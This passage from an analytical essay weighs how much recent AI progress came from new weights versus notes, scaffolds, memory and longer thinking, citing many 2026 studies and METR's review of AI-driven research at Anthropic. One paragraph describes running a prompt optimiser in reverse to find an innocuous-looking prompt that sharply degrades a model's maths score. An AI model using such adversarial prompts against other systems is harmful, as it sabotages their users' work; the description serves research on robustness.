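Left to Solve, a public website that a student in France launched on 26 November, may be the nearest thing to a lasting version. Anyone's coding agent can pick an open problem and submit a proof, which the site adds to a public record if Lean accepts it. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* reports 2,616 solutions within days, many of them to minor questions about integer sequences. If agents use the record as mathematicians use published lemmas, later problems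 should become easier to solve for models whose weights haven't changed.

The new inequality, found after three days, shows that a model can take at least one original step on a problem that experts had failed to solve for 18 years. It doesn't refute Byrnes's prediction about models with fixed weights, because that prediction concerned long chains of new concepts.

### Do the gains keep coming?

Knowledge outside the weights can become the main source of new ability only if each gain makes further gains easier, or at least no harder. In most of these experiments, further gains got harder. ACE gained 14.4 points on AppWorld from its first pass through the practice tasks, and only 2.6 more from up to four further passes. GEPA found its best prompt for the instruction-following task after 678 attempts, and found nothing better in the remaining roughly 2,900. Once GPT-4o had saved its program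 for the Game of 24, it had nothing left to learn about the game.

How a system searches affects how soon it stalls. When GEPA always revised its best prompt so far, it improved by 6 points on average across four tasks, and one run got stuck after a single success. Keeping a variety of prompts doubled the average gain to 12 points. The Darwin Gödel Machine shows a similar pattern. Progress soon tapered off when the original agent made all the modifications, and when the system kept only its latest version, one bad change could hold back later versions. When agents modified themselves and the system kept the full archive of earlier versions, the best score kept rising during the 80 rounds. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would continue to improve.

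Memory can also make run-time computation more productive. On WebArena's shopping tasks, Ouyang and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Flash make five attempts and choose the best. This raised its success rate from 39.0% to 42.2% without notes, and from 49.7% to 55.1% with notes and lessons drawn from comparing the attempts. Repeatedly refining a single attempt soon stopped helping, because by then it had usually either succeeded or failed beyond recovery.

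The levelling off may be due as much to the benchmarks as to the models. AppWorld has a fixed set of apps and quirks, and once the notes cover them there is little more to write. Human culture never ran out of things to learn in this way. But these experiments can't show continued growth, so they don't support a forecast of it. The longest ran for about two weeks.

### What limits knowledge outside the weights

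The most obvious limit is how much text a model can take in at once. Notes must therefore leave things out, and models sometimes do this badly. *Agentic Context Engineering* describes a run in which Dynamic Cheatsheet's notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and the model was solving 66.7% of its tasks. At the next step, the model condensed the notes to 122 tokens, and its success rate dropped to 57.1%, lower than the 63.7% it achieved without notes. The paper's method, ACE, prevents this by having software change one entry at a time.

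A model can do better with edited notes than with a full record of its earlier work. On the 2024 AIME exam, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 50.0% with edited notes in its input and 26.7% with a full transcript. The right amount to keep varies widely by task. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) automates the choice, and the resulting contexts ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens.

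A larger store outside the input avoids the input's space limit, but the system then has to find the right entry. Suzgun and colleagues saw GPT-4o's answers to science questions get worse when the software retrieved unsuitable examples. *SkillJuror* (2026) cites work in which agents with large skill libraries failed both because the library took up too much of their input and because they chose the wrong skill.

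Stored mistakes can do little harm if they are random. The model that judged success for ReasoningBank was right only 72.7% of the time, and results barely changed when the researchers simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90%. Systematic errors are worse, because a faulty rule can spoil every later task of the same kind. Even a little text can do a lot of damage. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find instructions that make a model fail, and found a prompt that mentions honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins but still describes the task correctly. It cut GPT-5 Mini's score on the 2025 AIME from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model copied a placeholder from the instructions in place of its answer.

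Weak judgement is probably the most serious limit. ACE was tested on labelling items in financial documents, where running the task gives no sign of whether a label is right. With correct answers to learn from, its score rose from 70.7% to 76.7% as it worked through the test. Without them, its notes lowered the score to 67.3%. In December 2025 Google DeepMind set a mathematics agent called Aletheia to work on 700 open Erdős problems, with one component proposing solutions, another checking them and a third revising them, without a formal proof checker. The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't* reports that of the 200 answers the researchers could clearly grade, 68.5% were wrong and 6.5% were useful. A system that stored those answers as lemmas would have based its later work mostly on errors. OpenAI's October results had few early withdrawals, which suggests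 much better judgement, but they came from newer models with new weights.

Even a perfect checker verifies only the statement it is given. Agents on Left to Solve have produced valid proofs of statements that people had translated wrongly into Lean. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes how experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which constraints and scoring rules would lead the search to valid solutions. What they learned was itself external knowledge, supplied by people.

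Finally, knowledge outside the weights may be useless for other models or tasks, though the evidence is mixed. Prompts that GEPA evolved on the small Qwen model raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points, about three quarters of the gain from prompts evolved on GPT-4.1 Mini. The scaffold that the Darwin Gödel Machine evolved on SWE-bench raised the Polyglot score from 14.2% to 28.9%, but the one it evolved on Polyglot added only 4.5 points on SWE-bench. ReasoningBank's lessons helped Gemini 2.5 Flash choose the right next step on unfamiliar kinds of website, but it completed only 1.6% of whole tasks there, up from 1.0%.

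Weaker models also gain less from keeping notes. GPT-4o-mini scored 20.0% on the 2024 AIME with detailed instructions but no notes, and 13.3% when it kept notes and looked up earlier problems. It solved too few problems to save much of value, and it had trouble applying what it did save. Giving it notes from stronger models had mixed results. The human-written skills in SkillsBench did help smaller models, so a weak model can use good advice on some tasks. But to improve on its own, a model needs weights that are already good enough to produce that advice and recognise it.

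## How much of recent AI progress came from training?

Experiments with frozen weights show that a model can improve from its own notes, but not how much of the progress of the past few years came from this, because developers changed the weights, the scaffolds and the length of models' thinking, often all at once. Researchers have compared systems that differ in only one of these. In most of the comparisons, new weights account for the larger share of the gains, although longer thinking makes the shares harder to judge.

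### Why credit is hard to divide

Suppose an AI system scores 20 on some test. A year later it has new weights and a store of notes, and it scores 70. Researchers then test the other two combinations and get these (invented) results:

| | No store | With store |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 20 | 30 |
| New weights | 40 | 70 |

The total gain is 50 points. If we add the store first, it accounts for 10 points and the new weights for 40. If we change the weights first, they account for 20 points and the store for 30. The store's share of the gain is therefore either a fifth or three fifths, depending on the order, even though the four scores are the same.

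One solution from game theory is to average each one's gain over the possible orders. The weights then get (20 + 40)/2 = 30 points and the store gets (10 + 30)/2 = 20. But the weights alone add 20 points and the store alone adds 10, so the remaining 20 of the 50 points appear only when the system has both. Averaging splits those 20 points equally between the weights and the store.

The result also depends on the starting point. The Darwin Gödel Machine's evolved scaffold accounts for about 35 of the 39.5 points gained in that experiment under the same averaging, but only because the original scaffold was so bare. Adding run-time computation as a third factor makes eight combinations, and most published studies test only a few of them.

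### Converting improvements into training compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit for comparing improvements. Suppose a model trained with computation C scores higher after developers add an improvement, such as a new tool. If reaching that score without the improvement would have taken training computation C′, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

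For example, an agent scaffold called LATS explores many possible lines of action and reflects on its failures. With LATS, GPT-3.5 outscored GPT-4 with a simple prompt on a set of programming problems. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 took 10 times as much computation to train as GPT-3.5, so the compute-equivalent gain was more than 10. But LATS used about 80 times as much computation at run time.

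Most of the improvements reviewed had a gain above 5, and many had a gain above 20. These figures come from other researchers' papers and often apply to a single kind of task, whereas more training helps with almost everything. A calculator, for example, helps only with arithmetic.

Some improvements that avoided expensive retraining still used gradient descent. Teaching a model to use a web browser took further training, though only about 0.01% as much as the original training. Other improvements, such as prompting the model to reason step by step, worked by adding run-time computation. The improvement closest to external knowledge was a database that the model searched for passages similar to the text it was processing. This gave a gain of 43 on one dataset and almost nothing on two others. People had written the passages, and the model needed some extra training to use them.

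Better training has produced gains of this size repeatedly. Epoch AI measures software progress by how fast the training computation needed for a given level of ability falls. Its best guess is a factor of 10 per year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. A one-off improvement worth a factor of 10 therefore matches about a year of progress in training.

### Better data may explain much of the progress

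A factor of 10 per year seems too fast for better algorithms alone. At that rate, efficiency would have improved a millionfold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two networks have fairly similar designs. Epoch AI thinks much of the gain may come from better data. Developers used to train on raw web pages, but they now filter the text heavily and add training material written by other models. In an early example of distillation, a small model called DistilBERT kept 97% of a larger model's ability with 3% of the training computation.

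Another possible explanation is that some algorithms help more as training runs grow. One study found that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older kind of network in a small training run and 26 times as efficient in one 30 times larger. A single invention from years ago could therefore look like a series of new ones because developers keep scaling up. Epoch AI expects that both explanations are partly right but isn't sure they account for the whole gain.

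If better data is the main cause of recent AI progress, that progress has depended heavily on knowledge that people and models built up outside any network. It still counts as progress from training, because the data improved models by changing their weights.

The estimates are weakest for post-training, where recent gains have been concentrated, because developers publish little about how much computation they spend on it.

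### How much came from longer thinking?

Reinforcement learning changes a reasoning model's weights and also teaches it to think for longer before it answers. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord tried to separate the two effects by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with an earlier Claude model that he assumed was its starting point.

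The reasoning model's score rose by nearly the same amount each time the number of tokens doubled. Ord used this trend to estimate what the model would score if it wrote only as much as the earlier model did. He credited any advantage over the earlier model at that length to reinforcement learning, and the rest of the gain to longer thinking.

| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
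|---|---|---|---|
| Hard competition maths (MATH level 5) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| Graduate science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Practice AIME maths exam | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Even if these shares are right, they don't support Soares's view, because thinking longer is not the same as accumulating knowledge outside training, even when a model writes 30 times as much.

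The shares also depend on which change is counted first. Ord counted the change in weights first and the longer thinking second. The reverse order would mean first giving the earlier model 30 times as many tokens, which his data don't cover. If that model couldn't use the extra tokens, longer thinking would add nothing until reinforcement learning had taught the model to use them. Averaging the two orders on the MATH test would then give reinforcement learning 20 of the 34 points and longer thinking 14. The earlier model would probably have gained something from extra tokens, so a fair split lies between this one and Ord's.

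In a later paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compared the gains from longer thinking with those from more reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's charts for its o1 model, 100 times more thinking raised the score on AIME problems from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more computation for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The line for reinforcement learning is half as steep on these logarithmic charts, so matching the effect of 100 times more thinking would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Developers could make increases that large at first because they had started with so little. Ord argued that they soon wouldn't be able to, and that most further gains from this kind of training would have to come from longer thinking.

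Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that much of the benefit comes through longer outputs, but treats the 10,000 figure with caution because Ord read it off a few points on charts with no numbers on one axis, and because better algorithms can make reinforcement learning produce gains much faster. Reinforcement learning also lets models do tasks they couldn't do before with any amount of thinking. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2's new weights let it reach that score with about 5 million.

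Another objection is that bigger jobs take more tokens, just as they take people more hours. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes measuring the cost of an AI's computation as a fraction of what a person would cost for the same task. Redwood, a non-profit that works on AI safety, suspects that most of the progress in 2025 came from models doing larger tasks at about the same fraction of human cost. This is a judgement, which Redwood illustrates with invented data.

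Some evidence now supports its premise. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, looked at 289 software and cybersecurity tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take to do it.

The same research found that newer models gain more from extra tokens. AISI estimated the length of cybersecurity task, measured in human working time, that the leading models could complete with 80% reliability. It was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. Older models gained less, so the gap between generations widened as the token budget grew. Much of the recent progress therefore resembles the 20 points in the invented example that neither change produces alone, because it depends on both new weights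 and long thinking.

### New models in old scaffolds, and old models in new ones

Scaffolds are easier to compare, because researchers can run the same model in several of them. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collected scores on SWE-bench Verified. In the SWE-agent scaffold, the success rate rose from 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 73.2% with Claude Opus 4. In mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model little more than a command line, it rose from 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5. Each time, the newer model added about 24 points while the scaffold stayed largely the same.

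Changing the scaffold made less difference. GPT-4o scored between 23.2% and 38.8% depending on the scaffold, and the newer Claude Opus models scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. The range is much narrower for the newer models, but they also had less room to improve. Compared with the worst scaffold, the best one removed about a fifth of GPT-4o's failures and about a sixth of Opus's, though the Opus figures mix two versions of the model.

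Scaffolds seem to have mattered a great deal in 2024. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best ones raised success on SWE-bench by almost 40% late that year. New models in a basic scaffold didn't match the previous generation's best agent. The gap had begun to close by late 2025, but AISI couldn't tell why. Scaffolds may have become less useful, the test may have become too easy, or engineers may not yet have adapted their scaffolds to the newest models.

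The essay *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the recent improvement in practical ability came from two scaffolds, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and that METR's time horizons miss it because METR uses its own plain scaffolds. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested this by repeatedly resampling the results to see how often each product beat METR's scaffolds. Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the resamples with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex in only 14.5% with GPT-5. But METR's tasks run without human help, whereas programmers usually work alongside these products, so the essay could still be right about everyday use.

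In the most careful comparison, *What Does a Harness Buy?* (October 2026), Liu and Han ran seven models in three scaffolds, which they call harnesses. They also repeated runs with nothing changed, because an agent may fail a task on one run and pass it on the next by luck. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, repeating a run typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks. Swapping the scaffold also changed 13%, and swapping the model changed 26%. The table gives the average number of tasks that four of the models solved.

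| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 10.5 | 14 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22 | 22 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.5 | 20.5 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36.3 | 37 | 38 |

Most of these models differ in size and developer, so the gaps between them don't measure progress over time. The two DeepSeek models come closer, since one replaced the other. The replacement solved eight more tasks in OpenCode, 1.5 more in Claude Code and 1.5 fewer in mini-SWE-agent. How much new weights help can depend on the scaffold, although with only 45 tasks, chance could account for much of the variation.

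Liu and Han also ran a new model in an old scaffold. Claude Opus 5 solved 35 or 36 of the hardest tasks in the current version of Claude Code, and its score in a release from a year earlier was within one task of that. The year of engineering between the two releases made no measurable difference to how many of these tasks the model solved.

In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) instead kept one model fixed and ran it in 35 successive releases of the scaffold Qwen Code. The later releases did not solve a significantly larger share of 50 programming tasks, but they used nearly twice as many tokens. Fifty tasks are too few to reveal a small difference between two releases, but a large and steady improvement across all 35 releases should have been visible.

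### When the scaffold makes a large difference

Other results seem to contradict these. In 2026 Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public leaderboard that runs 18 models on a range of agent tasks. Scaffolds explained more of the variation in scores than models did, after allowing for cost and differences between the tests. In the best cases, changing the scaffold gave the same accuracy for a hundredth of the price. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites large differences between scaffolds on the same leaderboard. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in a general-purpose scaffold, and GPT-5 scored 46% and 12% in the same two.

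These results show that an unsuitable scaffold can hide half or more of a model's ability. They don't show that better scaffolds have driven progress, and Gundlach and colleagues say they can't tell from their data whether scaffolds have improved over time. It is also hard to tell a good scaffold from an easy test, because most scaffolds in leaderboard data appear on only one benchmark (*Agent Evaluation Reliability*, 2026).

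A scaffold can also compensate for a small context window. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) limited a model's input to 20,480 tokens, far less than current models can take. A scaffold that shortened old tool results and intervened when the agent was stuck raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. Together, the studies suggest that a bad scaffold greatly reduces performance, but that once a scaffold is adequate, further engineering adds much less.

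Even a large scaffold effect would only weakly support Soares's view, because people designed most of these scaffolds. Automatically evolved scaffolds are more relevant, but only part of their gains could come from knowledge that helps with new tasks. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) divides the gains into overfitting to the test tasks, extra run-time computation and a remainder, which is an upper limit on the gain from such knowledge. The paper also cites a finding that evolving a scaffold doesn't reliably beat making more attempts with the same budget.

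Fewer tests of this kind have been done on memory. In September 2025 Anthropic reported an internal test in which agents searched for information over many steps. Removing stale material from the model's input improved performance by 29%, and adding a memory tool as well brought the improvement to 39%. The memory tool therefore improved performance by about 8% over removing stale material alone, which is useful but far smaller than the difference between generations of models on SWE-bench.

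### Has the main source of gains moved away from new weights?

Models now match or exceed experts on many tests. By 2025 they scored up to 60% higher than biologists with PhDs on AISI's open-ended questions. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of a set of long programming tasks. If expert-level scores were enough to start the shift that Soares predicts, older models with good scaffolds and a growing store of notes should be keeping pace with newer ones.

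There is little sign that the main source of gains has moved to knowledge that AI systems accumulate for themselves, and it probably has not. In software engineering, which has the best evidence, new models brought large gains in old scaffolds, while old models gained little from new releases of a scaffold. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has accelerated also concerns newly trained models. The only other serious explanation for recent gains is longer thinking, and models had to learn in training to use it well.

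This conclusion is less secure than the number of studies suggests, because standard benchmarks begin every task with an empty store. In the notation of the freeze test, they measure

A(W₁, E₀, C) − A(W₀, E₀, C)

which is the gain from new weights when neither model has accumulated anything. An agent could learn a great deal from a year's work at a company, and its benchmark score wouldn't change. The studies of scaffolds don't fill this gap, since they mostly compare software that people wrote.

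The tests are also becoming too easy to measure further gains. When a model already solves 99.4% of the tasks, neither new weights nor a better store of outside knowledge can raise its score much. Developers have harder internal tests and know how much they spend on each stage of training, but they publish little of this.

A direct test would keep one model in service for a year with its weights frozen while its store grew. Researchers would then compare it with a newly trained model that had no store, on new tasks and with the same number of tokens. Testing the new model with the old one's store would complete the four combinations in the invented example. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Developers have little commercial reason to run it, since they usually replace a model before its store has grown for a year.

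## Will knowledge gained outside training end up back in the weights?

AI developers can train the next version of a system on knowledge the current version gains while its weights are fixed, whereas natural selection could not write human culture into genes. An ability might therefore begin as external knowledge and enter the weights later through gradient descent. Such an ability would need both training and accumulated knowledge, so it could not be attributed to only one of them.

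### How AlphaZero turned search into weights

AlphaZero, the program that learned chess by playing against itself, is the clearest example. Its neural network takes in a position and produces a probability p(a) for each legal move a, along with a number v that estimates the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Before each move in its practice games, the program explored 800 possible continuations. It decided which move to explore next by picking the highest value of

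Q(a) + c × p(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

Here Q(a) is the average result found so far after move a, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried that move, N is the total number of tries and c is a constant. The search therefore began with moves the network rated highly and shifted towards those that had produced good results.

Suppose the network gave a quiet pawn move a probability of 10%, but the search found that it led to strong positions and spent 480 of its 800 tries on it. The search's own figure for that move, π(a), is then 60%. After the game ended with result z, gradient descent adjusted the network to reduce

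(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

(plus a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large). This pushed the probability of the pawn move from 10% towards 60% and made v a better forecast of the result. The next search started from a better network, so it could spend its 800 tries on more promising lines and find still better moves for the network to imitate.

AlphaZero kept nothing from these searches except what it trained into the network, so with frozen weights it would have played its millionth game no better than its first. But training also depended on the search to find better moves for the network to imitate, so it isn't useful to attribute AlphaZero's chess ability to just one of the two.

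DeepMind's 2017 paper *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* measured how much of this ability ended up in the weights. AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor that played only Go, had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. A player rated 400 points higher should score about ten times as many points as the opponent, so the network alone would almost never have beaten the full program. But the network alone was nearly as strong as the 2015 version of AlphaGo, which was rated 3,144 with search. Training had moved into the weights roughly as much skill as the earlier program had with search, and adding search to the better weights still made the program much stronger.

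### The same loop in language models

A language model can go through the same loop if someone can check its answers. Eric Zelikman and colleagues showed this in 2022 with a method called STaR. They had a model with 6 billion weights write out its reasoning on multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, and kept the reasoning whenever it led to the right answer. When the model got a question wrong, they gave it the answer and asked for reasoning that would lead to it. They trained the original model on all the reasoning they had kept, then used the improved model to write more. The final model answered 72.5% of test questions correctly, compared with 60.0% for a copy trained on the answers alone. It almost matched GPT-3, which was about 30 times larger.

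Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which developers now use heavily, works on the same principle, with the model's long reasoning serving the same purpose as AlphaZero's search. Developers could also train models on what agents discover after release. The computer-checked proofs that agents produced in the autumn of 2026 would suit this well. Training on them might make a model better at proving other theorems, which storing the finished proofs in a file would not do by itself.

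The loop depends on a supply of hard problems that the model sometimes solves, even if only once in 1,000 attempts, because the developer needs successes to train on. It also needs a sound way to check the model's work. Each of Zelikman's questions had five options, so bad reasoning could reach the right answer by luck and end up in the training data. AlphaZero didn't have this problem because the rules of chess determine who won. In fields without a reliable check, training on an agent's notes could put its mistakes into the weights, where they are harder to find and remove than in a file.

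### When is a note worth training in?

Even sound knowledge may not be worth the cost of training. Suppose an agent reads a note of 5,000 tokens on every call, at a price of one dollar per million tokens. The note then costs half a cent per call. If training the same knowledge into the weights and testing the result costs F dollars, the note has n tokens and each token costs p dollars, training pays for itself after

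F / (n × p)

calls. With F at 50,000 dollars, that is 10 million calls. How long this takes depends on who needs the note. The numbers here are all invented.

| Situation | Calls needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| A popular product with 10 million calls a day | 10 million | 1 day |
| A company with 50,000 calls a day | 10 million | 200 days |
| One person with 20 calls a day | 10 million | about 1,400 years |
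| The company, if repeated text costs a tenth of the usual price | 100 million | about 5½ years |
| The company, training in 100 such notes at once | 100,000 | 2 days |

The last case is the most important for AI developers. A developer that is training a new model anyway can add many discoveries at little extra cost. Generally useful knowledge will therefore tend to enter the weights with the next release, while one person's preferences will stay in a file.

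A good lookup system makes training less attractive. If only one call in a hundred needs the note and the software loads it only then, the company needs a billion calls before training pays for itself. Training is also less attractive for information that changes often. A price list that changes every 90 days would need about 111,000 calls a day to recover the cost of training before the list went out of date, whereas someone can edit a file in seconds.

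The calculation also leaves out some risks that are hard to express in money. New training can damage old abilities, and the developer may not notice until a customer complains. A model trained on one customer's secrets might reveal them to another. A company can delete a confidential file, but it has no dependable way to delete one fact from a network. Goodhart, the IBM engineer who defended fixed weights, also told IBM that a model that keeps learning could behave differently for different users, which raises security and consistency problems.

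On the other hand, knowledge in the weights takes up no room in the model's input, and the model can use it even when nothing prompts it to look something up. If Byrnes is right that a model can't master a deep new field from its notes, training does far more than save tokens. Developers can also train a general skill into the weights and keep the details outside them, as Li and colleagues did when they trained models to use notes.

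### Methods that update weights after release

If a model could safely update its own weights every night, much of this calculation would change, because knowledge would no longer have to wait for an expensive training run. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. IBM describes three families of methods for limiting it. The first is replay, in which the model goes over old material while it learns the new. Others add fresh capacity to the network for each new skill, or restrict how far important weights can move. A well-known method of this last kind, DeepMind's elastic weight consolidation (2017), adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

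L = L(new) + λ × Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the value of a weight after the old training, Fᵢ measures how much the old tasks depend on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Weights that matter little to the old tasks can change freely.

In 2025, MIT researchers introduced SEAL, a method in which a model reads a passage, writes out what follows from it, and then trains on what it wrote. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for writing material that leads to better answers after the update. Without the passages in view, the model answered 47.0% of questions about them correctly, compared with 33.5% after training on the passages alone. But it tended to forget earlier passages as it learned later ones.

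Google Research tried to deal with forgetting through nested learning, a network design in which parts of a model update at different speeds. The Decoder's *Google's Nested Learning aims to stop LLMs from catastrophic forgetting* describes a version in which the fastest part updates every 16 tokens and the slowest every 16 million. The fast parts handle the current input, and the slow ones store what seems worth keeping. A test model called HOPE did better than standard designs on language and reasoning tests, though the margin over its closest rival was small and the largest version had only 1.3 billion weights.

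In October 2026 Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni of Google Research described a way to move knowledge from the fast parts to the slow ones. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, the model alternates between a waking phase, when it holds new information in short-term memory, and a sleep phase, when it takes no input. During sleep it switches on small sets of unused weights, trains them to reproduce the contents of short-term memory, and then clears that memory. It also writes practice examples that mix knowledge from different fields, filters them and trains on the best. When the model learned to translate into one unfamiliar language after another, it kept almost all of its ability in the earlier ones, whereas ordinary fine-tuning caused forgetting. People still set the training rules and the network's overall design.

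This kind of continual learning is gradient descent continued after release. If it becomes standard, systems will keep getting more capable while people use them, but much of that gain will be stored in the weights.

### What companies had shipped by December 2026

Leading developers have not put this into their general products. The reasoning models that companies use still don't learn continuously and need the same guidance repeatedly, according to Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026). The developers instead ship better note-keeping. In 2026 Anthropic introduced a feature called "dreaming", which Techzine's *Anthropic introduces "dreaming" for Claude Managed Agents* describes as a research preview. Between sessions, the system reviews an agent's past work and stored notes, looks for recurring mistakes and reorganises the notes. The name is reminiscent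 of Google's method, but Anthropic's feature does not change the weights.

Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested dreaming on the video game Pokémon Red. Claude's notes wrongly placed a building on the far side of a mountain, so whenever Claude left the building, it treated the mountain as already crossed. It fell off the same ledge three times and then walked back to the previous town. The researchers then ran dreaming on the same notes. The model compared them with the session log, found and corrected the error, and reached the next city in just under 2,000 steps.

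The same research shows how much a model's note-keeping depends on its weights. Over about 10,000 steps, the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 filled 413 files with nearly a million characters and won one of the game's badges. Fable 5, released in June 2026, wrote about 43,000 characters in ten files and won four. The newer model was probably also better at the game, so its tidier notes explain only part of the difference in badges.

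Smaller companies do sell updates to the weights. Trajectory, a start-up with 18 employees, lets customers connect an open model to their own software, collect data on how well the model works and retrain it automatically. Inc. Russia lists the legal AI company Harvey and the chipmaker Nvidia among its customers. Each customer improves a separate version for its own work, so one company's secrets don't mix with another's. Devotion AI Labs keeps the leading model fixed and adds a second model that learns how an organisation works and rewrites prompts before they reach the first.

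### Does the lack of continual learning hold AI back?

In 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that written prompts are a poor substitute for learning through practice. He asked readers to imagine teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending her away at the first mistake, and writing instructions for the next student, who has to play well from the instructions alone. No one would learn the saxophone that way. He thinks human workers are valuable mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make many small improvements as they practise.

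Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's approximations will always need updating. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he thinks language models represent about a quarter of intelligence and calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". Mark Girolami, Devotion's chief scientist, told Tech.eu that models fail to learn from an organisation's experience mostly because of how people design and deploy AI systems, and that this may not be a basic limit of the networks. Both men have founded companies to solve the problem, which gives them a reason to think it important and solvable.

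Patel himself set out the opposing view in 2026, that a long enough input can replace updating the weights. Recent progress also counts against the strongest version of his 2025 argument. AI systems proved famous conjectures without continual learning, because developers kept releasing better models and the systems kept notes during each project.

His argument holds up better for ordinary jobs. In a 2026 McKinsey survey of 1,719 executives, cited by Tech.eu, about 80% said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37% said it had added anything to their organisation's earnings, nearly the same share as the year before. Models' lack of knowledge about how each company works could explain part of that gap, but so could slow reorganisation and the cost of the software. The lack of continual learning probably limits how well a model fits a particular workplace more than it limits the ability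 of the next general model.

### AI research done by AI

When an AI system finds a better way to train models, the discovery happens outside training but improves models only when it is used to train them. Soares's comparison has no close counterpart for this, because human scientists have not spent the past few centuries improving natural selection.

The best evidence on how fast this is happening comes from METR's study of Anthropic, which estimated that the company's benchmark scores were growing 1.9 times as fast as before. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. It attributes roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI. On a simple reading, the pace without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

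Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports figures between 1.1 and 2.9 from different analyses of the benchmark data. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR says this lower figure may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, both of which would make the acceleration look larger than it is. Staff estimated in informal polls that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

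Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that details about what drives the speed-up could help other companies go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

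Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress. In August 2026, the company reported that its models had not reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July already had. On 10 November, Anthropic declared in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that a day earlier, the company had published a document saying that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the document was about a single model, while the filing was about where the company's research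 is heading.

People still direct the work. METR learned that AI speeds up research at Anthropic mostly by assisting staff, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but it is much weaker at choosing goals.

### Could research outrun training?

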